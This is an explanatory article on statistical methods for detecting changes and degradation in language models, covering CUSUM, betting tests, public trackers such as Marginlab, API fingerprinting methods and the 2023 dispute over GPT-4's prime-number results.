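average time ≈ (exp(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²), with b = h/σ + 1.166

Here σ is the standard deviation of a day's score, and d is the total's average daily change, ignoring the floor, divided by σ. Adding 1.166 corrects for the total changing once a day instead of continuously. With 50 newly drawn tasks a day, σ is about 7 points, so h/σ is 4 and b is 5.166.

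If nothing has changed, the total tends to fall by 2 points a day, so d = −2/7. The formula gives (19.14 − 2.95 − 1)/0.163, or about 93 days between false alarms. After a permanent fall of 4 points, the total tends to rise by 2 points a day, so d = +2/7. The formula gives (0.05 + 2.95 − 1)/0.163, or about 12 days to detect the fall. Both figures are averages, and a false alarm can come much sooner than day 93. About a quarter of 30-day periods would contain one, compared with 79% for the daily significance test.

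A tester could also get a false alarm every 93 days by looking at each day separately and declaring a change when the score is 16 points below the baseline. The two rules then differ only in speed:

| Permanent fall | Average delay with CUSUM | Average delay with the one-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 27 days | 45 days |
| 4 points | 12 days | 24 days |
| 8 points | 5 days | 8 days |
| 20 points | 2 days | 1.4 days |

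CUSUM detects small, lasting falls sooner than the one-day rule, which is slightly quicker to detect a collapse. A tester can use both, with somewhat higher thresholds because two rules give two chances of a false alarm. To detect rises too, the tester needs another running total with the signs reversed, which roughly doubles the number of false alarms.

These calculations assume that the tester knows the baseline exactly. A baseline measured over ten days, or 500 runs, has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the true rate is 54% and the tester uses 56%, the total no longer tends downwards on ordinary days, and false alarms occur about every 27 days instead of every 93. If the tester's baseline is too low, false alarms become very rare but real falls take longer to detect. A longer baseline is therefore as important as a well-chosen threshold.

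Repeating the same 50 tasks also helps, if the baseline comes from those tasks. In the example with 25 easy and 25 hard tasks, σ falls from 7 to 5.1 points. The same allowance and threshold then produce a false alarm about every year and a half, and still detect a four-point fall in about 14 days. Lowering the threshold to 17 points brings false alarms back to one every 93 days but cuts the detection delay to about eight days.

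### When the baseline moves

Page-Hinkley is a version of CUSUM that uses the running mean of all scores so far as its baseline, so it does not need a separate baseline period. Each day the tester adds (running mean − score − δ) to a total, where δ is the allowance, and declares a change when the total is more than λ above its lowest point so far. Measuring from the lowest point has the same effect as CUSUM's floor at zero.

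The public tracker AI Stupid Level uses this method, running separate detectors for coding, reasoning and tool use on each of 25 models (*AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring*, 2026). It feeds them each day's median score. For coding and reasoning, δ is 0.01 and λ is 0.30. For tool use, λ is 0.50 and the statistic must stay above it for three daily runs. A detector becomes active after ten days of data and restarts whenever the operators change the test. The operators chose the constants by trying different values on past scores.

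A moving baseline can make the test miss a real fall. The constants imply scores between 0 and 1, so on a 100-point scale δ is 1 point and λ is 30 points. Suppose a model has 50 days of steady scores and then falls permanently by 4 points. The running mean moves down slowly, and the total passes 30 on the 12th day after the fall. But if the fall comes after only ten days, the lower scores soon make up most of the history and pull the mean down. The total climbs to about 24 points after 30 days and then shrinks, so the alarm never comes unless noise pushes the total over the threshold. With ten days of history, a permanent fall has to exceed about 4.5 points to trigger an alarm.

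AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that on 13 November the three detectors tracking the model had 50 to 52 days of history and had found no sustained decline. This is reasonable evidence against a large fall during that period, or a moderate one after a long steady stretch. However, a lasting 4-point fall in the coding score in the second week could have gone undetected. Also comparing recent scores with a fixed baseline would help reveal slow or early changes.

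AI Stupid Level has a faster check for sudden failures. Every hour, each model attempts two fixed problems twice. The tracker compares the last 6 and 24 hours with the previous week and raises an incident if the score has fallen by at least 12 points and a t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. When the operators inserted artificial falls from 100 to 50 into past data, this check caught all 22, with a median delay of four hours.

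Hourly checks are another form of repeated testing. With 25 models and two time windows, the tracker makes 1,200 comparisons a day. A threshold of 0.01 alone could allow as many as 12 false alarms a day on average, though they would cluster because consecutive windows overlap. Most of the protection must therefore come from the 12-point minimum. The test with artificial falls shows that the check can detect a drop by half, but that is much larger than the changes users usually argue about.

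### Betting against "no change"

CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm if the tester keeps running it. Another family of tests limits the chance of ever giving one, however often the tester looks. These tests are usually explained as a game in which a bettor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Every bet must be fair, meaning that the bettor cannot expect to gain if the claim is true, so a large profit is evidence against the claim.

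The amount that a stake of 1 becomes is an e-value, which is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. When the bettor reinvests everything each round, the wealth after many rounds is the product of the payoffs. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits the chance that this wealth ever reaches 1/α to α if nothing has changed. A tester who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm can therefore check the wealth after every run and declare a change if it reaches 20.

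A bet that the coding assistant's solve rate has fallen from 56% to 48% multiplies the wealth by 0.52/0.44, or 1.18, for each failed task and by 0.48/0.56, or 0.86, for each solved task. If the true rate is 56%, the average multiplier is 0.44 × 1.18 + 0.56 × 0.86 = 1, so the bet is fair. A day with 24 tasks solved out of 50 multiplies the wealth by 1.9, and a day with 28 solved multiplies it by 0.53. If the rate has already fallen to 48% when the betting starts, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about five days.

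If the fall comes later, the test takes much longer to detect it. After 30 days without a change, the bettor will typically have lost almost everything, so a fall on day 31 would take about 35 days to detect. The tester can avoid this delay by topping the wealth back up to 1 whenever it drops below 1. The logarithm of the wealth then behaves exactly like a CUSUM with an allowance of about 4 points and a threshold of about 19. The delay returns to about five days, but topping up cancels the lifetime guarantee, and a false alarm comes about every 110 days. A lifetime guarantee suits a regulator checking a certified model for a limited period, but the average time between false alarms is more useful for a tracker meant to run for years.

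Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, gave an early demonstration of betting tests on language models. Their audit compares a baseline model with a current one:

1. Both models answer the same prompts.
2. A scoring program gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is.
3. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier batches, turns the baseline's score b and the current model's score b′ into a payoff of (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).
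4. The auditor multiplies the wealth by this payoff and declares a change if the wealth reaches 20.
5. If there is no alarm, the auditor trains the network again with the new scores included.

If the two models behave alike and ε is zero, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the average payoff is 1. A bad network lowers the test's power but does not add false alarms, because the auditor always sets the bet before seeing the scores. The network's output stays between −½ and ½, which keeps the payoff above zero.

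The tolerance ε lets small changes pass. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average difference φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network of the chosen type could achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the average of 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) is at most 1 + ε, which is never more than exp(ε). Dividing by exp(ε) keeps the bet fair for all changes within the tolerance, so the bettor can expect to profit only from a larger change.

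To test the method, Richter and colleagues trained the safety behaviour out of three small open models and saved ten stages of each. They set ε to zero and measured toxicity. For Llama 3, the test detected even the stages closest to the original in almost 80% of trials of 2,000 prompts, and it detected the more damaged stages sooner. They also compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. In 24 trials per model, with 4,000 prompts each, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%, which means at most one false alarm per model. The mathematical guarantee is a better reason to trust the 5% limit than these trials, because even 24 trials without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of almost 12%.

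Richter and colleagues then trained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary language tasks and found that it became more toxic each time. With the tolerance set to 0.0038, the distance caused by changing only the model's sampling settings, the test detected all five versions every time. At much higher tolerances it detected none of them consistently, as intended. But in two cases it raised an alarm in three of 24 trials when the estimated distance was within the tolerance. They put the probability of this at 8.6% at most. That is the probability of exactly three false alarms at a 5% rate, while the probability of three or more is about 12%. Neither figure is small enough to suggest a fault in the method, and the distances were only estimates.

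Another experiment used translation. The tolerance was the distance between Llama 3's results with plain prompts and its results with prompts that included examples. The test nearly always detected the switch to Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, after only 100 prompts. The change was large, raising the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 0.17 to 0.30.

The audit needs an automatic score for the behaviour in question, and Richter and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are hard to design for deception and similar behaviours. The audit may also miss a change that appears only with a rare trigger. The provider may withdraw the baseline model, so an outside auditor needs to store its answers in advance. A few hundred prompts run quickly if the task is to continue a sentence, but a coding tracker that runs 50 tasks a day would need a week or more to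 get through them.

Later work by Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, deals with an uncertain baseline. It studies monitors that check whether a simulated environment still matches a mathematical model of it. In one example, the model puts the probability that a move succeeds between 0.65 and 0.85. A bet that pays 1.1 after a success and 0.4 after a failure is fair across this range because its average payoff never exceeds 1; even at 0.85, it is 0.995. If wind has raised the true probability to 0.95, the average payoff is 1.065, and the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 67 moves.

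The same principle applies to a tracker. If a tester knows only that the assistant's baseline is between 52% and 60%, bets on a fall must be fair even at 52%, so they make a profit on average only if the rate drops below that. Kurečka and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of uncertain models, a betting monitor can match or beat any other monitor with the same false alarm limit. The difficulty is choosing good bets. Their method usually needed less time than earlier monitors in 925 tests across 23 simulated environments, but they did not test it on language model scores.

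### False alarms and missed changes in practice

The formulas depend on assumptions about noise and baselines that may fail in use. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested five common detectors on census records about income. Each simulated month had 30 daily batches from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. One of the detectors was the population stability index, which sorts values into bins and measures how far the proportions have moved. With the usual threshold of 0.2, it gave these results:

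| Records per day | Average days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0.0 |

The cause is a fixed threshold applied to samples of different sizes. With ten equal bins and n records, the index of an unchanged column averages about 9/n. At 50 records that is 0.18, almost at the threshold, and each of the 14 columns in the data was another chance to cross it. Any rule such as "warn me if the score falls five points" has the same weakness. If the coding assistant gets 50 new tasks each day, its score will be at least five points lower than on a given earlier day about 30% of the time, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

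Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms for the other detectors but makes them somewhat less sensitive. Theory predicts this, but in the detailed results the average number of false alarms is the same with and without the correction at every batch size. The corrected threshold of 0.007 is also wrong for 14 columns; it should be 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. The study is good evidence about the stability index at small sample sizes, but it provides no evidence about the value of the correction.

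A detector can also look reliable on the data used to set its threshold and then fail on new data. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) applied CUSUM to internal signals from a small language model during further training. The detector caught all three kinds of deliberate damage in every test, within 10 to 60 training steps. But its threshold came from only two healthy training runs, and it gave false alarms on a healthy run left out of the calibration. The operator of a public tracker should therefore count false alarms in a stable period that was not used to choose the detector's constants.

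Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, found the opposite problem, in which detectors missed a large decline. The study followed language models through long conversations, where each turn is a new observation, like a new day in a tracker. In 100-turn conversations about budgets, stock levels and similar records, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20.

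Şenol tested CUSUM, Page-Hinkley and other detectors on signals that can be measured without knowing the correct answers, such as whether a model's reasoning was consistent. One test replayed completed sessions of shorter mathematics tasks and switched partway to sessions in which the model was less accurate because it could see its earlier replies. With thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate, the best configuration detected 6.7% of the shifts. This is hardly better than the 5% expected from a detector that ignored the data and raised alarms at random at the same rate.

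Part of the reason was the choice of signals. As the model's accuracy fell, its repeated answers became more alike and its reasoning in some cases became more coherent, so a detector set to flag a drop in similarity or coherence raised no alarm. The 100-turn conversations also lacked a stable baseline, because accuracy began to fall almost immediately, even when the questions stayed equally easy. A tracker that starts after a model has already got worse lacks one too.

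The detectors also failed because a single conversation contains little data. Şenol calculated how large a drop from 80% accuracy must be for a test on the last 20 turns to detect it 80% of the time, at a 5% false alarm rate. Spreading that 5% over 67 looks raises the limit considerably, and the detectors in a simulation needed larger drops still:

| Conversations combined | One look | 67 looks | Simulated detectors |
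|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | 38 points | about 50 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 15 points | 20 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 9 points | 10 points |

The real changes in question difficulty lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30 points. When Şenol removed the general decline by giving the models a correct summary at each turn, a CUSUM on accuracy itself caught these changes within 33 turns in six of 18 conversations for one model and one of 18 for another. Combining six conversations let it catch all three patterns of change in both models. But each model had only two combined series without a change, and one of those four set off a false alarm. Even with no false alarms in two unchanged series, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%.

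One detector in the study, ADWIN, never raised an alarm because its code left out part of the formula. Correcting the code did not change the study's conclusions, but a lack of alarms from a broken detector can be mistaken for a stable system. An operator can check for such faults by adding artificial drops of realistic size to past data and seeing whether the detector catches them, as AI Stupid Level did with its hourly check.

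### The Marginlab alarm

In January 2026, an independent tracker run by Marginlab appeared to confirm many users' suspicion that Claude Code had got worse. The tracker tested Claude Code on 50 SWE-Bench Pro tasks every day. The pass rate over the previous 30 days was 54%, based on 655 runs, compared with a baseline of 58%. Marginlab reported the drop as statistically significant.

Whether the fall was significant depends on how precisely the baseline was measured. If 58% was the exact true rate, the standard error of the new rate is √(0.54 × 0.46/655), or 1.95 points. A fall of 4 points is then 2.05 standard errors (p = 0.04), just beyond the usual threshold of 1.96. But if the baseline also came from 655 runs, its own error raises the standard error of the difference to 2.74 points. The fall is then about 1.5 standard errors (p = 0.14), which is not significant. If all runs were independent,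 the baseline would have needed about 6,500 runs for the fall to reach 1.96 standard errors, or 130 days at 50 runs a day.

The tracker's later thresholds suggest that its operators did treat the baseline as exact. The news report *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives them as 13.8 points for 50 runs (one day), 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. For an exact baseline of 56%, the standard formula gives 13.8, 5.2 and 2.6. The one-day threshold matches, but the other two are too low even for an exact baseline.

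If 58% and 54% are rounded, the fall could be anything from 3 to 5 points, or 1.5 to 2.6 standard errors if the baseline is exact. The tracker also compares days, weeks and months, and updates them daily, so noise is more likely to push at least one comparison past a 5% threshold. On the other hand, if the tracker used the same 50 tasks throughout, the formula for independent runs overstates the noise. With the mix of easy and hard tasks in the earlier example, the fall would be about two standard errors even if the baseline came from only 655 runs. The results of individual tasks would show how much noise there was.

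The methods for repeated looks also give a borderline result. Against an exact baseline of 58%, a bettor who happened to choose the best fixed alternative, 54%, would have turned a stake of 1 into about 8.5 over the 655 runs, well short of the 20 needed for an alarm. At 50 runs a day, 655 runs take about 13 days. Over that time, a CUSUM with an allowance of 2 points would have reached 26 or more, against an alarm threshold of 28. The evidence therefore justified a closer look at Claude Code but was too weak to establish a fall.

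In the discussion that frontpage copied, a co-author of the original SWE-bench objected that running only 50 tasks once a day could by itself explain much of the movement in the scores. He recommended 300 tasks, run five or ten times a day. With the same mix of fixed tasks as before, this would reduce the standard deviation of a day's score from 5.1 points to 0.9 or 0.7. The tracker's operator estimated that 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at normal prices, so the recommendation, which requires 30 to 60 times as many runs, would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day. Averaging scores over weeks is cheaper but takes longer to detect a change.

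The co-author also mentioned overloaded servers as a source of random variation. Other commenters replied that a tracker should include this variation because customers experience it too. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, Marginlab always runs the latest release of Claude Code, so its scores measure the whole product, including the harness.

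A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team then confirmed that the company had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January, as soon as it found the problem. Some readers took this as proof that the tracker had been right. The fault makes a real decline more plausible, but its dates do not fit a decline over 30 days very well.

At 50 runs a day, the fault could have affected about 100 runs over two daily tests or 150 over three. To lower the average of all 655 runs by 4 points, it would have had to cut the success rate by 26 points on two days or 17 points on three. A drop that large would probably have exceeded the tracker's one-day threshold of 14 points on most of those days. If the fault had instead lowered the success rate by 8 points for three days, the 30-day average would have fallen by only 1.8 points. Chance could easily account for the remaining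 2.2 points, which are about one standard error, though an earlier change to the product could also have contributed.

Knowing the dates makes it possible to compare the runs from 26 to 28 January directly with the others in the same window. With 150 runs in one group and 505 in the other, the standard error of the difference is 4.6 points if the runs are independent. Even this test would have an 80% chance of detecting the fault only if the success rate fell by about 13 points. Anthropic did not say in its reply how much the fault had reduced the assistant's success rate.

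## Changes in the outputs and changes in the score

Marginlab's tracker recorded only whether Claude Code passed or failed each task. A test that compares the outputs themselves can detect a change with a few dozen very short queries, but users may not notice or mind that change.

### Three meanings of "the model has changed"

Suppose a provider updates the coding assistant, and it starts writing longer comments in its code. Its outputs have changed, but if the code passes the same tests, the behaviour the tester cares about has not changed.

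Suppose the assistant starts putting its code between two rows of backquotes, which chat programs use to display code neatly. This is a change in behaviour, and the score may fall to zero because a customer's software that runs the reply directly will crash on every task. But the assistant can still write the same code, and deleting the backquotes restores the score. Its capability, meaning what it can do when suitably prompted, hasn't changed. It would have lost a capability only if no reasonable prompt or format produced working code.

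A tester can show that a model's outputs have changed by using replies to almost any prompt. Showing a change in behaviour requires prompts from the situation of interest and a way to score the replies. Showing a loss of capability also requires trying other ways of asking, because a single prompt may have stopped working for a trivial reason.

### Comparing two sets of outputs

A two-sample test checks whether outputs from before and after a possible change could have come from the same distribution. The tester chooses how to measure the distance between the two sets of outputs, then works out how large that distance would be by chance.

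A permutation test compares the observed distance between two groups with the distances obtained by shuffling the data between them. Suppose four replies before an update have 10, 12, 13 and 15 words, and four replies after it have 16, 18, 19 and 21. The averages are 12.5 and 18.5, a distance of 6. If nothing changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and every division of the eight replies into two groups of four was equally likely. There are 70 such divisions, and only the actual one and the same division with the labels swapped give a distance of 6 or more. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029.

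With three replies in each group there are only 20 divisions, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1, however different the replies are. With large groups, a computer tries a few thousand random divisions instead of all of them. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it assumes that the replies are interchangeable if the model has not changed. If a tester collects the first set at night and the second at a busy hour, the test may detect a difference in server load rather than a change in the model.

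The distance determines which changes the test can find. In an early systematic treatment, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated several questions about a provider's model, such as whether the provider has compressed it or added a watermark, as one two-sample problem. Their method measures the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is the square root of

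average similarity of two old replies + average similarity of two new replies − 2 × average similarity of an old reply and a new one

Suppose a model gives one-word replies and its probability of answering "yes" rather than "no" falls from 90% to 70%. Two old replies agree with probability 0.82, two new ones with probability 0.58, and an old and a new one with probability 0.66. The expression equals 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66, or 0.08. It would be zero if the probabilities had stayed the same.

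*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this test on resellers that claim to offer well-known models. It found that one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave outputs statistically different from those of the official versions on one mathematics and one science benchmark. The paper warns that passing the test does not prove a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

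A tester can also compare measurable features of the text. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had each of five OpenAI models write 2,000 fictional reviews, along with news stories and tweets. They scored the texts for features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary, and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distributions of each feature. This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of old texts but only 45% of new ones have fewer than 100 words, the gap at 100 words is 15 percentage points. With 100 texts in each set, the largest gap must be about 19 points to be significant at the 5% level. With 2,000 in each set, it must be about 4 points.

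Testing many features raises the chance of a false alarm. Dima and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction and Fisher's method, which combines k p-values into the statistic −2 Σ ln pᵢ and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Three features with p-values of 0.10 give a combined p-value of 0.03, which is valid only if the features are independent. If they are nearly the same measurement, the three results contain little more evidence than one, and the combined p-value should stay near 0.10. A tester can avoid this problem by shuffling whole texts and recalculating the combined statistic each time.

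Dima and colleagues found that simple features could distinguish language models. However, the OpenAI models they compared differed in size and generation, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether these features would reveal a small update to one model.

### Reading the probabilities of one token

Some providers return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the chosen token. These log probabilities measure the model's distribution directly, with slight noise, while the chosen token is only one random draw from it.

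Suppose an update raises the probability of a token from 30% to 31%. To detect this by counting how often the token appears, with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, a tester would need about 33,000 queries before the update and 33,000 after. The same update raises the natural logarithm of the probability by 0.033. If the tester reads this logarithm directly, and server noise makes it vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, about 13 queries on each side are enough.

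*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. The tester repeats the query and averages the log probability of each token. The distance between two periods is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods and n is the number of tokens. A permutation test gives the p-value.

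The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They trained some versions a little further, deleted some of the parameters in others and added random noise to the rest. For each method in the table, a test compared ten rounds of queries to the original model with ten to an altered version. The accuracy measure, AUC, is the probability that a test on an altered model gives a larger distance than a test on an unaltered one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

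| Method | Outputs compared in each round | AUC | Yearly cost of one round an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | Answers to 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Replies of 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The confidence intervals for the first two accuracies overlap, so the difference in cost is clearer than the difference in overall accuracy. Log probability tracking reliably detected a model with 0.1% of its parameters deleted, whereas the algebra test needed about 6% and model equality testing needed half. Log probability tracking could also detect a single step of further training on one conversation, unless the training used LoRA, a technique that makes much smaller changes to the parameters.

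At one query an hour, collecting the ten new queries used in these tests would take ten hours after a change. For the 189 endpoints they monitored, the researchers compared each set of 24 hourly queries with the previous 24. Monitoring time across all the endpoints totalled 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. A 5% threshold would have allowed nearly 19,000 false alarms. They therefore reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

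An S of 1.0 means that the typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. The 37 changes the method reported in the field were therefore large shifts in the first token's distribution. The method can detect tiny changes in the laboratory, but it may not have reported smaller shifts in the field.

The rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. It ranged from 2.2 at Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models, to zero across 19 OpenAI endpoints. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The provider that hosts such a model can still change the parameters or the software, so the model may be less stable than users expect.

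The method has two main limits. It needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. It also misses changes that don't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes long replies end sooner.

### Prompts at a tipping point

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes Black-Box Border Input Tracking, a method for detecting changes in models whose APIs return only text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the output. At low temperature, even a tiny change in the model can make one of those tokens appear every time.

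If the scores of two tokens differ by g and all other tokens are negligible, the model chooses the higher-scoring token with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)), where T is the temperature. A small change δ in the gap changes p by about δp(1−p)/T. The standard deviation of a single draw is √(p(1−p)), so the signal-to-noise ratio of one query is

δ√(p(1−p)) / T

With an exact tie, p(1−p) is 1/4 at every temperature, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. Without a tie, p(1−p) shrinks much faster than T, and the ratio falls to zero. For a change of 0.01 in the gap, the ratios are:

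| Temperature | Tokens exactly tied | Tokens one point apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | practically 0 |

Exact ties between token scores should almost never occur, but computers round the scores, and server noise can change which token is chosen in a near tie. To find suitable prompts, the researchers sent thousands of very short inputs three times each at temperature zero and kept those whose first output token varied. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints. The search costs less than a cent per endpoint on average.

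For monitoring, they chose up to five such prompts per endpoint and sampled each 50 times to establish a baseline. They then sampled each prompt three times at every later check. The distance, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies. It equals 0.5 when the output changes from an even split between two tokens to only one of them.

A single check is weak evidence of a change, because when two outputs are equally likely, three draws all match a quarter of the time. This happens for all five prompts in one check out of 1,024. With daily checks of 53 endpoints, that would mean a false alarm about every 19 days. The researchers therefore required the average distance to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four.

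On altered versions of nine open models, the method had an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. At the same cost, model equality testing had an AUC of only 0.61, even at temperature zero, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year.

The researchers then monitored 53 real endpoints for 23 days and found changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the host redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, points out that a customer who missed the announcement would have received the new model under the old name. Two other changes, both to the same DeepSeek model at other providers, may have been similar substitutions. The researchers had no record to check the remaining five against.

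### What an alarm means for users

These methods need only short histories because each query provides a lot of information about the model. One query with ten times the signal-to-noise ratio can replace a hundred queries with the lower ratio. Log probability tracking used a baseline of 24 queries in the field, whereas Marginlab would have needed a baseline of about 130 days for its four-point fall to be statistically significant.

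The same sensitivity makes the alarms hard to interpret. One step of training on one conversation is unlikely to affect anyone's work, yet it can trigger an alarm in the laboratory. An improvement can also trigger one, because the distance doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. One of the field alarms, at the provider Chutes, probably came from a superficial change in the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens. The text of the tokens changed, but their probabilities stayed the same. Switching hardware can also change the probabilities, and the method cannot distinguish this from a new model.

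The absence of an alarm also gives users little reassurance. A tracker that sends "x" directly to the model would have missed the January fault in Claude Code, because the fault was in the harness.

How sensitive a test should be depends on its purpose. A researcher who needs to repeat an experiment exactly may want to know about any change, but a customer checking that a reseller is supplying the right model does not want an alarm whenever the reseller moves to a different server. *KBF* (2026) criticises model equality testing for its sensitivity to such changes, and instead compares a model's most likely answers to questions at the edge of its knowledge, which change far less often. Another option is to set a tolerance for small changes, as Richter and colleagues do in their audit.

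A sensitive test can also trigger a more expensive one. An alarm gives a probable date for the change, so the tester can make one planned comparison of task scores before and after that date instead of checking for a drop every day. This works only if the tester has already stored results from the old model. Chauvin considers small changes acceptable but wants providers to disclose them, so that customers can check their own uses.

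### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In July 2023, a study appeared to show that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had almost completely lost an ability in three months. GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, are now obsolete, but the dispute over the study shows how a real and very large change in behaviour can look like a loss of capability.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. They also asked for code-only solutions to 50 easy LeetCode problems and submitted the responses to the site's automatic judge.

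| Test | Model | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about primes | GPT-4 | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Correct answers about primes | GPT-3.5 | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Code accepted as written | GPT-4 | 52% | 10% |
| Code accepted as written | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 2% |

Chance cannot explain these results. GPT-4's score fell by 95 points, while the standard error with 500 questions was about 0.7 points in each month. Its average reply also shrank from 821 characters to fewer than four, because the June version usually skipped the reasoning and just answered "No".

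The press treated this as a collapse in ability. Confino (2023), in the Fortune article *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem...*, wrote that the percentages showed how often GPT-4 recognised 17077 as prime, but that number was one of 500 examples.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers were prime, so "yes" was always the correct answer. They repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Even when the models appeared to reason, they typically listed the possible divisors and then gave an answer without doing the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that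 only their habitual guess had changed.

The effect of a habit is easy to calculate. If a share π of the numbers are prime, and a model says "prime" for a share s of the primes and a share f of the composites, its score is

πs + (1 − π)(1 − f)

A model that outputs "prime" 97.6% of the time regardless of the number has s = f = 0.976. It scores 97.6% when every number is prime, 50% when half are and 2.4% when none are. The difference s − f measures whether the model distinguishes primes from non-primes, and here it is zero. A test that contains only primes cannot measure f, so it cannot separate a skilled model from one that usually outputs "prime" whatever the number.

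Chen and colleagues revised the study in August and added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84% to 51%. The researchers drew the new numbers at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. A model that calls these numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%, while one that always answers "composite" would score 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30 to prevent the first shortcut. GPT-4's 84% does not prove that it used this shortcut, but even a balanced test can leave open whether a model lost ability if many of the questions are too easy. GPT-4 may still have been able to recognise even numbers in June, because a fixed habit of answering "composite" would hide that ability.

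The coding result has a clearer explanation. The June versions put backquotes around their code although the prompt asked for code only, and the judge rejected the extra text. Once Chen and colleagues removed it, GPT-4's success rate was 52% in March and 70% in June. The customer who ran the replies directly would have seen the success rate fall by 42 points, although the code had, if anything, improved. With only 50 problems, the 18-point gain is not quite significant in an unpaired comparison (p = 0.06).

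A change in format can also create an apparent gain. The revised study tested both models inside an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions, and GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In at least one case, the March version found the right answer but failed to put it in the format the agent's software required.

The revision also compared some changes with ordinary variation between runs. The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27% of the questions on an opinion survey. Two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% of questions for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the difference came from the update. This is evidence that the outputs changed, but it doesn't measure ability, since opinion questions have no correct answers.

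Another new test is harder to dismiss as a quirk of scoring. The models had to count "happy numbers", which eventually reach 1 when you repeatedly replace the number with the sum of the squares of its digits. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 scored 83.6% in March and 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, it scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. The instruction had almost stopped helping, which supports the authors' view that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. The June version might still have been able to count happy numbers with a different prompt, but these results can't tell us whether it could. Narayanan and Kapoor showed that the original study contained no evidence of lost capability, which does not establish that no capability was lost.

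They had a general reason to expect capabilities to last, because models acquired them in a long and expensive first stage of training that developers did not repeat, while updates mostly adjusted behaviour. That argument is weaker today because developers also use later stages of training to improve mathematics and coding, so an update can also change capability.

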